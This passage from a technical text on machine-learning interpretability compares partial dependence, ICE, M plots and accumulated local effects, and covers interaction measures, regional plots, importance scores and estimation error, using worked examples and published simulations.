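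Like Palar and colleagues' measure of variation between rows, this score cannot distinguish a rise from an equally large fall. In the four-row model, the half for *x* is therefore zero and the half for *g* is 3.65, which gives a score of 1.83. If a model predicts *s* × *t*, where both features are −1 or +1, the score is zero even though the model is purely an interaction. *H*² is 1 for this model when all four combinations are equally common.

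### How large a score has to be

Because fitted models rarely come out exactly additive, Friedman and Popescu compare each score with scores from artificial data without interactions:

1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Shuffle its errors among the rows and add them to its predictions, which gives a new set of outcomes.
3. Refit the full model to these outcomes and compute the scores.
4. Repeat, ten times in their examples, and subtract the average artificial score from the real one.

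Friedman and Popescu tested this on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 independent features, of which only eight affected the outcome. The true formula multiplies functions of the first three features, includes an interaction between the fourth and fifth, and adds separate terms for the remaining three. To find which features each one interacts with, they first used a version of *H* that compares one feature with all the others together, then scored pairs, and then used a three-feature version. They found the interaction among the first three features and the one between the fourth and fifth, and no evidence of others among the ten features they examined. They note that real data seldom have such clear distinctions.

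One analysis of the Boston data showed strong evidence of interactions involving five features, including interactions of the number of rooms with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio. The age of the homes was not among the five, although the curves for age diverged clearly in Goldstein and colleagues' random forest. The two analyses used different models, and an interaction in one model may not appear in another.

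Dependent features are a common reason for such differences. If *x* and *w* are nearly equal in every row, *x*² and *x* × *w* give nearly the same predictions, so a model can use an interaction to represent a curved effect of *x* alone. Friedman and Popescu call these interactions spurious. Their artificial data keep the original features, so models fitted to those data can also pick up spurious interactions, and comparing against these models partly corrects for the problem. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that biased partial dependence curves inflate *H*.

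The scores also take a lot of computation. Each PD function needs a value at every row, and each value is an average over every row, so 1,000 rows take a million predictions per function. Ten features have ten one-feature functions and 45 two-feature functions, so they take 55 million predictions before any refitting. Most analysts would use a sample of the rows, as Herbinger and colleagues did in their comparison.

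### Regional plots

*H* gives a number for each pair but doesn't show what the interaction looks like. Regional plots do this by dividing the rows into groups with similarly shaped curves and drawing a PD curve for each group. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bike rentals by hour of the day, where the average curve hides a difference between working days and other days that separate curves show.

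REPID finds the groups with a decision tree:

1. Subtract from each row's ICE curve its own mean over the grid, so that only differences in shape remain.
2. At each grid value, add up the squared distances between these centred curves and their average. Sum the results over the grid.
3. Try every possible split of the rows on every feature except the plotted one, and keep the split that makes the total for the two groups smallest.
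4. Repeat within each group until a stopping rule applies.

In the four-row example, the grid for *x* runs from 0 to 4. The centred curves are 2*x* − 4 for rows 1 and 2 and 4 − 2*x* for rows 3 and 4, and their average is zero. Each curve's squared distances from that average sum to 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40, so the total is 160. Splitting on *g*, the only other feature, reduces the total to zero. The regional PD curves are 10 + 2*x* for *g* = 1 and 10 − 2*x* for *g* = 0.

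The share of the total that a split removes also measures the interaction. Here the share is 100%, however large the separate effect of *g* is, because centring removes that effect. This measure ranked the interactions correctly in the three REPID settings with altered effects or correlations.

A regional plot is most useful when several features interact with the plotted one. In another of Herbinger and colleagues' simulations, the slope of *x*₂ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on *x*₁ and *x*₃. They fitted a random forest to 500 rows with six features. REPID split first on *x*₃, removing 83.5% of the differences in shape, and then on *x*₁ in both groups, removing another 14%. A two-feature plot of *x*₂ and *x*₃ would have averaged over *x*₁.

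VINE, Britton's method described earlier, works in the opposite order, clustering the curves first and then deriving the rules. In the same simulation, two clusters matched *x*₃ well. When VINE started with five clusters, it merged those with similar rules, leaving three that still mixed curves of different shapes.

Herbinger and colleagues applied REPID to a random forest that predicts survival for 891 Titanic passengers. The average curve for age falls until about 20 and is flat afterwards. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops sharply between birth and the twenties. For women in the upper or middle class, or with expensive tickets, it is high at every age. Splitting the passengers into these groups removes 64% of the differences in shape between their individual curves.

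REPID makes separate groups for each plotted feature, which becomes confusing when an analyst wants to compare several features. GADGET, from the 2023 paper, looks for one set of groups that suits all the chosen features. It also works with SHAP values and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which average small changes over nearby rows only. In a simulation where the sign of *x*₁'s effect depends on whether *x*₃ is positive, GADGET split the rows at *x*₃ = −0.003 and removed 99% of the differences in shape for all three features together.

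### Sample size and stability

Every split leaves fewer rows for each curve. Herbinger and colleagues also applied REPID to 332 Pima women, allowing up to three levels of splits and requiring at least 30 women per group. Three levels can produce eight groups, averaging about 40 women each. In the average curve for their support vector machine, skin thickness appeared to have no effect on the predicted risk of diabetes. The regional curves differed with blood glucose and the number of pregnancies, among other features, but left half of the differences in shape unexplained. More splits would have explained more but left even fewer women for each curve.

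A regional curve can also extend beyond its own group's data. In the four-row example, both lines run from *x* = 0 to *x* = 4, although the rows with *g* = 1 have *x* values of only 1 and 2. Decile marks for the whole data set would not show this, so each region needs its own.

Small changes in the data can change a decision tree's splits, particularly the lower ones. The REPID paper tested this with 30 simulated data sets of 2,000 rows and four kinds of model, refitting the model each time. The first split was always on the same feature. At the second level, the correctly specified model and the support vector machine always split on the same feature, but in one of the two groups boosted trees split on that feature in only 63% of runs and random forests in 70%. The third level varied more. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the refitted models may have learned different interactions.

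Dependent features can make the split misleading. If the four-row data had a third feature that always equalled *g*, splitting on it would give the same two groups, and the curves would not show which feature the model uses. The REPID paper proves that a correlation between the plotted feature and the others does not enter the splitting criterion. But the criterion uses the model's curves, including the parts in regions with no data, where the model's behaviour is largely arbitrary.

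In the GADGET paper, Herbinger and colleagues repeated the simulation with *x*₁ and *x*₃ at a correlation of 0.9, fitting a neural network to 1,000 rows in each of 30 repetitions. With partial dependence curves, the first split was on the wrong feature, *x*₁, in 30% of repetitions, but with ALE it was always on *x*₃. At correlations up to 0.7, all the methods chose the correct feature every time. So for strongly dependent features, it is worth checking whether the splits also appear with ALE.

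### Interactions among three or more features

A two-feature plot averages over a third feature just as a one-feature plot averages over a second, so it can hide opposite effects in the same way. Regional plots have the same problem if the splitting stops too early. In one GADGET simulation, the slope of *x*₁ depends on four other features:

| Group | Slope of *x*₁ |
|---|---|
| *x*₃ ≤ 0, *x*₄ > 0 | 1 |
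| *x*₃ ≤ 0, *x*₄ ≤ 0 | 4 |
| *x*₃ > 0, *x*₅ > 0 | −5 |
| *x*₃ > 0, *x*₅ ≤ 0, *x*₂ > 0 | −1 |
| *x*₃ > 0, *x*₅ ≤ 0, *x*₂ ≤ 0 | −3 |

The first split was always on *x*₃. Stopping there would give two regional curves with slopes of about 2.5 and −3.5, which don't match the slope of any row. With partial dependence, the algorithm went on to split both groups in 90% of the repetitions for boosted trees. For random forests, it split one group in 63% of the repetitions and the other in 73%.

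In that simulation, every split helps a little, so the algorithm can proceed one split at a time, but this is not always possible. Suppose a model predicts *x* + *s* + *t* + *x* × *s* × *t*, and each feature is −1 or +1, with all eight combinations equally common. Raising *x* from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 4 if *s* and *t* are equal and doesn't change it otherwise. But the two-feature PD for *x* and *s* is just *x* + *s*, because the product averages to zero over *t*. The same is true of the other pairs, so all three two-feature plots look additive and *H*² is zero for every pair.

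REPID fails here too. Splitting on *s* gives two groups, each with as many curves that rise by 4 as curves that stay flat, and splitting on *t* does the same. Neither split reduces the differences in shape, so the algorithm stops without splitting. Splitting on both would remove those differences completely.

The version of *H* that compares one feature with all the others does detect the interaction. For each of the three features, *H*² is 8/32, or 0.25. If a feature has a clearly positive score on this version but no high pairwise score, the model probably has an interaction among three or more features. The ICE plot for *x* also shows the interaction, as two bundles of lines with different slopes. Individual curves are therefore worth drawing behind a regional or two-feature average whenever there is room.

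## Correlated features: predictions where there are no data, and two other averages

Overwriting one feature can produce a flat of 20 square metres with seven rooms, and the model still has to extrapolate a price for it. The usual objection to partial dependence plots for correlated features builds on this in three steps:

1. When features are dependent, the plot needs predictions for combinations that never occur in the training data.
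2. The training data do not constrain the model's predictions for those combinations.
3. The plot includes those predictions, so its shape may reflect arbitrary behaviour of the model.

In the four-row example, computing the PD curve at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 takes 16 predictions, and eight of them are for combinations that no row has, such as *x* = 4 with *g* = 1. Researchers mostly write about "correlated" features, but any dependence that leaves gaps in the data has the same result.

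Some of the missing combinations are impossible, such as an adult two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilograms. Others are possible but happen to be absent from the data. Grömping considers the possible ones the more important problem, because it is reasonable to want predictions for them and the model's predictions may be poor.

How badly a model predicts where there are no data depends on its type. A formula of the right form, fitted to data from one region, can be reliable in another. Trees, forests and neural networks fit the data locally, so the data do little to determine their predictions where there are no rows.

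### A forest in an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built a data set with a hole in it. The outcome is

*Y* = 10*X*₁² + 1 (only if *X*₂ ≥ 0) + noise,

where both features lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each of the 1,000 rows falls into one of three quadrants with equal probability, and no row has both features above zero. They fitted a random forest and drew the ICE plot for *X*₁, with a dot at each row's own value and a different colour for rows with *X*₂ ≥ 0.

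All the dots on the curves for *X*₂ ≥ 0 lie to the left of zero. To the right of zero, where these curves have no data, they still rise roughly in proportion to *X*₁² because the forest applies the shape it learned from rows with negative *X*₂. About a third of the rows have *X*₂ ≥ 0, so wherever *X*₁ is positive, about a third of the predictions behind the PD curve are extrapolations. The PD curve alone does not show this.

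The extrapolation happens to be right here because the formula is additive. If the outcome instead fell with *X*₁ in the empty quadrant, the 1,000 rows would be the same, and so would the forest and its plot. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that whether such extrapolation is desirable depends on the application, and that different algorithms will probably extrapolate differently.

The dots require no extra computation, and they also explained the odd rise in the white-wine curves. In the diabetes model, the highest curves belong mainly to younger people, and the dots show that the predicted effect of thick skin on this group is an extrapolation.

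The dots also have limits. Each curve has only one dot, so a long stretch without a dot means little by itself. The warning sign is a group of similar rows with no dots in some range, which the analyst can see only by colouring the curves by the right feature. Even then, a dot of the right colour shows only that a row with that value of the second feature exists there, and its other eight or ten features may be quite different.

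### Two hundred rows along a line

Apley tested how extrapolation affects the PD curve, using 200 rows scattered along a segment of the line *x*₂ = *x*₁, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each feature. The outcome is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂². The two features are nearly equal in every row, but they differ enough for a model to tell their effects apart near the line.

Models that fit the data equally well can give very different predictions away from the line. At the point *x*₁ = 0.2, *x*₂ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84. A tree that split only on *x*₂ would predict about 1.44, the outcome of the rows with *x*₂ near 0.8, while a tree that split only on *x*₁ would predict about 0.24, the outcome of the rows with *x*₁ near 0.2. Both trees would fit the 200 rows fairly well, but neither prediction is close to 0.84.

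Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves, roughly the best size according to cross-validation, which tests a model on rows kept out of the fitting. The PD curve for *x*₁ is much too high at small values such as 0.2, because it averages in predictions that pair small *x*₁ with large *x*₂, and the tree overestimates the outcome in that empty corner. The PD curve for *x*₂ is too low at small values, because the tree underestimates the outcome in the opposite corner.

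A single tree might be unusually prone to this problem, so Apley repeated the test with neural networks and added noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the outcome. In each of 50 repetitions, a network with ten hidden units learned from 200 new rows. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in held-out rows, about as much as the noise allows (roughly 97.2%). Yet many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. Good test results therefore don't guarantee an accurate PD plot, because the test rows lie along the same line as the training rows.

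### Equal fit, unequal corners

Grömping's simulation measures how far apart equally good models can be. The outcome is

*Y* = 200 + *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₁*x*₂ + noise.

The features are normally distributed, with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. She drew 2,000 rows for each of three correlations (−0.9, 0 and 0.9) and fitted four models to each set. The table gives the results for a correlation of −0.9. Fit is the share of the variation in the 2,000 rows that the model explains. The error is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the true formula over a grid that includes the empty corners.

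| Model | Fit to the rows | Error over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with the interaction | 96.2% | 0.04 |
| Linear model without the interaction | 94.4% | 29 |
| Forest, one randomly chosen feature per split | 95.3% | 336 |
| Forest, both features available at every split | 95.3% | 133 |

The two forests fit the rows equally well, but one has two and a half times the other's error over the grid. An analyst could not tell from the training data which forest has the larger error. The linear model without the interaction fits the rows worse than either forest but predicts far better in the corners, because its form is nearly right.

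Some of this error would occur without the correlation. With independent features, the forests' errors were 84 and 32, because extreme values of both features together are rare even then. A correlation of −0.9 makes both errors about four times as large.

### Averaging over nearby rows only

One way to avoid extrapolation is to average only over rows that already have roughly the plotted value. This is the M plot:

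M(*z*) ≈ the mean of *f*(*z*, *c*ᵢ) over the rows *i* whose own value of the feature lies near *z*.

In the four-row example with a narrow neighbourhood, each grid value has one nearby row, so the M plot's values at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the four rows' predictions, 12, 14, 4 and 2.

Friedman rejected this average in *Greedy Function Approximation* because it combines the effect of the plotted feature with apparent effects that come only from its association with the other features. In the flat-price model, suppose that every additional 20 square metres comes with one more room. Then the M plot for area rises by 3,000 + 5,000/20 = 3,250 euros per square metre, while the PD curve rises by 3,000, the model's figure for area.

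An M plot can slope for a feature that the model ignores. In the ten-row example used earlier for the tree traversal, the M plot for *x* falls from 8 to 2, just as the faulty traversal's curve does.

In Apley's test with the tree, one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola, but the M plots for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are close to each other and each mixes both effects. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation for M plots. They do suit someone who knows only a flat's area and wants the model's typical prediction for flats of that size, but the plot's slope is not the contribution of area alone.

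### Small differences, averaged and added up

Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, also uses only nearby rows, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The computation has five steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row in an interval, predict twice, with the feature set to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge. Keep the row's other features, and subtract the lower-edge prediction from the upper-edge one.
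3. Average these differences over the rows in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The running total at each upper edge is the height of the curve there.
5. Subtract the curve's mean over the rows, so that the centred curve averages zero.

If the edges are *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and interval *k* contains *n*ₖ rows, the uncentred curve at the upper edge of interval *m* is

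ALE(*z*ₘ) = the sum over *k* = 1, …, *m* of (1/*n*ₖ) × Σ [*f*(*z*ₖ, *c*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)],

where Σ runs over the rows *i* in interval *k*. As the intervals shrink, each average divided by the interval's width approaches the mean slope of the CP curves among rows with that value of the feature. The ALE curve adds up these slopes.

In the four-row example, let the edges be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that each interval contains one row.

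| Interval | Row in it | Lower-edge prediction | Upper-edge prediction | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 (*g* = 1) | 10 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 (*g* = 1) | 12 | 14 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 (*g* = 0) | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 (*g* = 0) | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The uncentred ALE curve is therefore 2, 4, 2 and 0. Its mean over the four rows is 2, so the centred curve is 0, 2, 0 and −2. Only changes in height are meaningful, because the starting level of zero is arbitrary.

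The subtraction in step 2 removes the effects of correlated features that the M plot mixes in. In the flat-price model, both predictions for a flat include the same 5,000 euros per room, so the room term cancels and the ALE curve rises by 3,000 euros per square metre. In any additive model, the other features' terms cancel in the same way, so an ALE curve, like a PD curve, has the same shape as the feature's own term.

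In Apley's tests, the ALE curves for the tree were close to the true line and parabola, and those for the neural networks were close in all 50 repetitions. The result is more mixed for Grömping's forest with one feature per split. At a correlation of −0.9, the true PD curve for *x*₂ rises by 0.5 per unit. The forest's ICE curves rise slightly near their dots and fall elsewhere. At any value of *x*₂, more of them are falling than rising, so the forest's PD curve is almost flat. The ALE curve adds up the small rises near the dots and has roughly the right slope in the middle of the range, but falls slightly at both ends.

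ALE avoids extrapolation only if the intervals are narrow. With a single interval from 0 to 4 in the four-row example, the differences are +8, +8, −8 and −8. They average zero, as in the PD curve, and two of them come from setting *x* = 4 in rows with *g* = 1. But very narrow intervals contain few rows, so ALE curves can be unreliable in small samples.

Categorical features are a further difficulty. Adding up from left to right requires an order, which education levels have and postcodes do not.

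### Two features at once

The ALE plot for a pair of features shows only their interaction. The method divides the ranges of the two features into a grid and, for each data row in a cell, predicts at the cell's four corners. It takes the change along one feature at the upper edge of the other and subtracts the corresponding change at the lower edge. It then adds up these differences and removes each feature's individual effect.

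A two-feature ALE plot is easy to misread because it leaves out each feature's separate effect. Apley used boosted trees with 12 features to model whether 30,162 people in 1994 US census data earned more than 50,000 dollars. In the ALE plot for age and weekly working hours, the value for 75-year-olds falls by 0.5 on the log-odds scale between 35 and 80 hours. Adding back the separate effect of hours turns this into a rise of about 0.6, so longer hours still raise their predicted chance of a high income. For 25-year-olds, the interaction adds 0.3 over the same range. A two-feature PD plot includes the separate effects, so it doesn't need this correction.

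### Three correct curves for the same four rows

The three methods give three different curves for the same model and data.

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| M plot | 12 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| ALE, uncentred | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

None of the curves contains an error, because the model is a known formula and each curve follows its own definition exactly. They answer different questions:

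- **Partial dependence:** what would the mean prediction be if all four rows had this value of *x* and kept their own *g*? It is always 10.
- **M plot:** what does the model predict, on average, for the rows that have this value of *x*? Rows with small *x* have *g* = 1 and high predictions, so the curve drops sharply between 2 and 3.
- **ALE:** how does the prediction change for rows near this value when *x* moves a little, added up along the axis? Small moves raise the prediction where *g* = 1 and lower it where *g* = 0, so the curve rises and then falls.

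The differences come entirely from the dependence between *x* and *g*. If the data are the eight rows that combine each *x* from 1 to 4 with both values of *g*, the M plot and PD are both 10 everywhere. The ALE curve is flat too, because in every interval the prediction rises by 2 for one row and falls by 2 for another.

Each curve can also be misread. Raising row 2 from *x* = 2 to *x* = 4 would raise its prediction from 14 to 18, even though the ALE curve falls from 4 to 0 over that interval. The rising part of the curve comes from rows 1 and 2 and the falling part from rows 3 and 4, so no single row follows the whole curve. An ICE plot with dots shows this as two lines with opposite slopes, each with dots on only one half of the axis.

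### When the model's answers off the data count

Whether extrapolated predictions are a defect of the plot depends on what the plot is for. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. A fitted model is a function with an output for every input. If the aim is to know what this function does, its outputs where there are no data are as much a part of its behavior as any others.

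On this view, the PD curves in Apley's tests correctly described the tree. The tree predicts too much when *x*₁ is small and *x*₂ is large, and the curves include those predictions, as they should. They look wrong only when compared with *x*₁ + *x*₂², the process that generated the data. Someone about to deploy the tree might want to know how it behaves in these corners of the input space.

This reply is strongest when the model will be applied to such combinations. A lender's model, for example, may score applicants from a new region where income and debt are related differently. Grömping makes a related point about people who are unusual compared with the training data. A flexible model cannot be expected to predict well for them, but it will still return a number without any warning.

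The reply is weaker when the combinations are impossible or will never come up. The PD average then gives full weight to predictions that nobody will use, and these can outweigh the ones that matter. Most readers of a PD plot want to learn about flats or patients, and for that purpose arbitrary predictions where there are no data are noise. Someone can also deliberately make a PD plot misleading.

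The objection does not always matter in practice. In the census data, Apley's PD curves were nearly identical to the ALE curves, although features such as age, marital status and working hours are not independent. You can check by drawing both. The two curves have the same shape if the model is additive or, apart from sampling error, if the features are independent. If they clearly differ, the plotted feature must be dependent on other features and interact with at least one of them in the fitted model. That interaction may be real, or it may exist only because the model behaves arbitrarily where there are no data.

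### The dispute over interactions

Grömping argues that PD is the better average in principle, even for a model with no extrapolation errors. Her formula gives the exact curves, and a row's CP curve for *x*₂ has slope −0.5 + 0.1*x*₁, where *x*₁ is the row's own value. The table gives the slopes of the three averages at two values of *x*₂, calculated from her formulas.

| Correlation | Average | Slope at *x*₂ = 40 | Slope at *x*₂ = 60 |
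|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | PD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | ALE | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| −0.9 | M plot | −0.94 | −2.38 |
| 0 | all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | PD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | ALE | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | M plot | 1.94 | 3.38 |

PD does not change with the correlation, but ALE changes from a straight line to a curve that bends one way or the other, even though the model stays the same. Grömping objects that part of the interaction between *x*₁ and *x*₂ shows up in what should be the separate effect of *x*₂. In her view, ALE has the same flaw for slopes that the M plot has for heights, and she calls PD "the only conceptually convincing" plot of the group. She adds that ALE interaction plots then lack the part of the interaction that shows up in the one-feature curves.

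The ALE slopes still correctly describe the rows they are computed from. At a correlation of −0.9, rows with *x*₂ = 40 have an average *x*₁ of 13.6, so their CP curves have an average slope of −0.5 + 1.36 = 0.86. PD's slope of 0.5 is the average over all rows, most of which have *x*₂ far from 40. Estimating the effect of a small increase on the rows at 40 requires the slope of 0.86, but 0.5 is more useful for comparing this feature's effect in two data sets with different correlations.

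An even more extreme example is a model that predicts *x*₁ × *x*₂, where the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation *ρ*.

- The PD curve for *x*₁ is *x*₁ times the mean of *x*₂, which is 0 everywhere.
- For ALE, the slope of a CP curve is the row's *x*₂, and rows with a given *x*₁ have an average *x*₂ of *ρx*₁. Adding up these slopes and centring gives the parabola *ρ*(*x*₁² − 1)/2.

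Apley prints the parabola without dividing by 2, but the paper's definition of ALE gives the halved parabola. The curve without the division is the centred M plot.

Apley leaves open which of the two curves is more meaningful. If *ρ* is large and positive, raising *x*₁ increases the prediction for most rows with positive *x*₁ and reduces it for most with negative *x*₁, which a parabola shows but a flat line does not. But when the interaction is strong and the features are dependent, Apley doubts that either one-feature curve means much, and calls the debate largely academic because nobody should read such curves without the interaction plot. Grömping considers the defence of ALE flawed, because the same reasoning would justify the M plot's mixing of separate effects.

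*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2024) lists as a key advantage of ALE that interactions in the model do not affect ALE values. The example shows that this is wrong when features are dependent, because the model *x*₁ × *x*₂ consists only of an interaction and still has a curved ALE plot for each feature.

Every CP curve in the product model is a straight line through zero, so the flat line and the parabola resemble a row's curve only by chance. The choice between the averages matters most when neither is a good summary.

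### Separate curves over separate ranges

Grömping recommends drawing PD over ICE curves with dots. For strongly correlated features, she proposes a stratified PD plot. The analyst divides the rows into groups by the value of the correlated feature and draws a PD curve for each group, but only over the range of the plotted feature that occurs in that group. This leaves out most of the extrapolation. REPID and GADGET instead choose their groups by the shapes of the curves.

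She tried the stratified plot on the forest with the almost flat PD curve, splitting the rows into four groups by *x*₁. The curves for the three groups with larger *x*₁ rise, as they should. The curve for the lowest quarter falls slightly, although the formula's slope there is still positive for nearly every row. The stratified plot recovers most of the pattern that the single average had hidden, but it cannot correct the forest's errors.

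Her real example is the fuel economy of 392 cars, predicted from seven features. Engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. A random forest and a hand-built linear model with a few interactions fit about equally well, explaining 87.9% and 87.6% of the variation. The PD and ALE curves are fairly similar except for horsepower in the linear model, probably because that model extends its interaction to combinations such as high horsepower with a small engine, while the forest's curves are flat there. A formula extrapolates safely only if its form is right. For the forest, the stratified plot shows that fuel economy falls most steeply with displacement for the cars with the least horsepower, and hardly at all for those with the most.

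### Costs

ALE needs two predictions per row for one feature, however many intervals there are. PD with 50 grid values needs 25 times as many. For a pair of features, ALE needs four predictions per row, and PD on a 50 by 50 grid needs 625 times as many.

On Apley's laptop, the ALE curves for the census model took about 9 seconds each with 500 intervals, and the PD curves took about 9 minutes each with 100 grid values. The two-feature plots took 15 seconds with ALE and 35 minutes with PD, although the PD grid was only 20 by 20. The exact algorithms described earlier have since removed much of this difference for tree models, but not for neural networks or other slow models.

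ALE can also speed up PD. Grömping shuffles the plotted feature among the rows, which removes its association with the other features, and then computes an ALE curve. ALE and PD curves have the same shape when features are independent, so the result approximates the PD curve of the original data with two predictions per row. It extrapolates just as PD does, because the shuffled rows include the same unlikely combinations of feature values.

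### Importance scores

Feature importance scores involve the same choice between averages. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. The shuffled rows include combinations that never occur, so the score can reflect extrapolation. A conditional version mostly avoids this by shuffling only among rows with similar values of the other features, but it can give a low score to a feature the model relies on if that feature is strongly correlated with others.

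Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show the problem on a linear model in which two features have correlation *ρ*. If both have variance 1 and the first has coefficient *β*, the first feature's conditional importance is *β*²(1 − *ρ*²). At a correlation of 0.9 this is only 0.19*β*², and it approaches zero as the features become identical. An uncorrelated feature with a much smaller coefficient could then rank above the first feature, although a one-unit change in the first feature still changes the prediction by *β*.

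Importance scores based on SHAP values have a similar weakness when they condition on the other features. Suppose the model ignores the second feature because its coefficient is zero. With a correlation of 0.9, the average squared SHAP value is 0.39*β*² for the feature the model uses and 0.20*β*² for the one it ignores. The two scores approach the same value as the correlation approaches 1.

The simplest ALE-based score is the variance of the ALE curve over the rows. For an additive model it equals the variance of the feature's own term, however strong the correlations. But this score measures only the feature's separate effect, so Zhu and Apley also propose a total score that includes interactions. They skip the averaging in step 3 and link the individual differences from neighbouring intervals into several curves. One version links the smallest difference from each interval into one curve,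 the second smallest into another, and so on. The total score is the variance over all these curves. Zhu and Apley prove that it is at least the variance of the ALE curve, and equals it only if the model is additive in that feature.

The proof applies to smooth models with continuous features. The four-row example shows how little the score can detect when one feature determines another. With two intervals, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, the differences are +4 and +4 in the first and −4 and −4 in the second. The two linked curves are identical, so the total score equals the separate score and the interaction between *x* and *g* goes undetected. No method that stays close to the data could find it, because in these four rows *g* is always 1 when *x* is small and 0 when *x* is large.

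In jagged models such as forests, linking the smallest differences together, and the largest together, also turns random jumps in the predictions into apparent interactions, which inflates the score. A second version of the score evens out many of these jumps by linking rows with similar values of the other features.

In Zhu and Apley's simulations and real data, the ALE-based scores ranked the features much as permutation and SHAP scores did when the model extrapolated well, and took a fraction of the computation. When the model extrapolated poorly, the ALE-based scores agreed more reliably with reasonable definitions of the true importance, and with smaller training samples they varied less between repetitions.

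## How far the plotted curve can differ from the true relationship

The accuracy of a partial dependence (PD) curve also depends on whether it is used to explain the machine or the real world, a distinction Zhao makes. The curve describes the fitted model almost exactly, because it consists of the model's own predictions and only the choice of rows and grid values can change it. It is an estimate of how the feature and the outcome are related in the population the data came from, and that estimate can be wrong.

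*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) treats the plotted curve as an estimate of the true PD curve, which is the PD curve of the true function. The true function gives the mean outcome for every combination of feature values. Researchers know the true curve only in simulations, where they choose the function themselves. Sometimes the true curve does not exist, because it would average over impossible combinations of features, for which the true function has no value.

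### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of a PD or ALE curve into four parts. We can imagine a researcher who repeatedly draws new data from the population, each time fitting a new model and plotting a new curve.

- Model bias is the gap between the true curve and the average of the models' exact curves. A straight-line model of a curved relationship has this bias however much data it gets.
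- Model variance is how much the curve changes from one fitted model to the next because the training data differ.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error that comes from the rows or intervals used to compute the curve, and not from the model.
- Estimation variance is how much the curve of one fixed model changes with the rows that happen to be in the average.

At each grid value, the mean squared error of the curve is

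(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

For PD, the model bias at a grid value is the model's systematic error there, averaged over the other features' values in the population. This average includes errors at combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. The estimation bias is zero if the averaged rows were not used to fit the model. If they are the training rows, the estimation bias may not be zero.

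### Why the estimation variance falls as 1/*n*

For a fixed model, the PD at grid value *z* is the mean of *n* predictions, one per row. If the rows are independent draws from the population and the predictions at *z* have variance *V*, their mean has variance *V*/*n*. Quadrupling the number of rows therefore halves the typical error.

If half the rows in the population have *g* = 1, then in the model from the four-row example, half the ICE curves are at 18 and half at 2 when *x* = 4, so *V* is 64. The PD computed there from 100 random rows typically differs from its true value of 10 by √(64/100) = 0.8. With 400 rows, the typical difference is 0.4.

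Part of this error is only a vertical shift. Centring removes it by subtracting from each ICE curve its own mean over the grid, as REPID does. If the model is additive in the plotted feature, the centred curves of all rows coincide, so *V* is zero and any sample of rows gives the same centred PD curve.

With an interaction, some variance remains. In the four-row model with a grid from 0 to 4, the centred curves are 2*z* − 4 and 4 − 2*z*. They differ most at the ends, where *V* is 16, and they cross at *z* = 2, where *V* is zero.

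The estimation variance depends on the interactions in the fitted model, which may not be in the true function. Heiß and colleagues simulated data in which one feature, *x*₄, has a purely linear effect and another, *x*₁, interacts with a third. They deliberately overfitted a model to these data, so that it followed the noise as well as the pattern. The estimation variance on held-out rows was about 0.015 for both features, because the model had learned interactions with *x*₄ that do not exist in the true function.

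### Training rows or held-out rows

Analysts disagree about which rows to average over. Some prefer the training rows because there are more of them, while others prefer held-out rows because the model may have fitted noise in the training data. Okoli argues for fitting the final model to all the data and computing the curves from all the data too, since people will use that model.

Heiß and colleagues compared three strategies:

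- Fit the model to all the rows and compute the curve from the same rows.
- Fit it to 80% of the rows and compute the curve from the other 20%.
- Use five-fold cross-validation: fit five models, each to four-fifths of the rows, compute each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and average the five curves.

The experiments used three known formulas, each with two extra features that have no effect. The first is *x*₁ + *x*₂²/2 + *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.9. The second is the five-feature formula with a sine term that Palar and colleagues also used, and the third describes the interference of two waves. The models were XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and a generalized additive model (GAM) that also included smooth terms for pairs of features. Each had a tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. The data had 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and every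 combination ran 30 times.

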